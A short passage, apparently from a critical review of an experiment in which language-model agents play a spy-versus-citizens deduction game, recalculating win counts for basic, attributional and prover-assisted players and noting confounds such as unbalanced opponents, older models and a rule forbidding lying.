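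As spies, the basic players won 9.58% of their games, the attributional players 13.75% and the players with a prover 17.08%. Each kind of player appears to have played 240 games as the spy, 30 for each combination of four models and two kinds of opponent, so these percentages correspond to 23, 33 and 41 wins. The players with a prover won only eight more games than the attributional players, which could easily be chance. The opponents also differed, because each kind of player faced only the other two kinds. Spies with a prover therefore never played against citizens with a prover, while the other two kinds of spy did.

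All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o is the strongest. The rules also forbid lying, partly to avoid giving the prover contradictions, so the game leaves out much of what makes people's intentions hard to infer.
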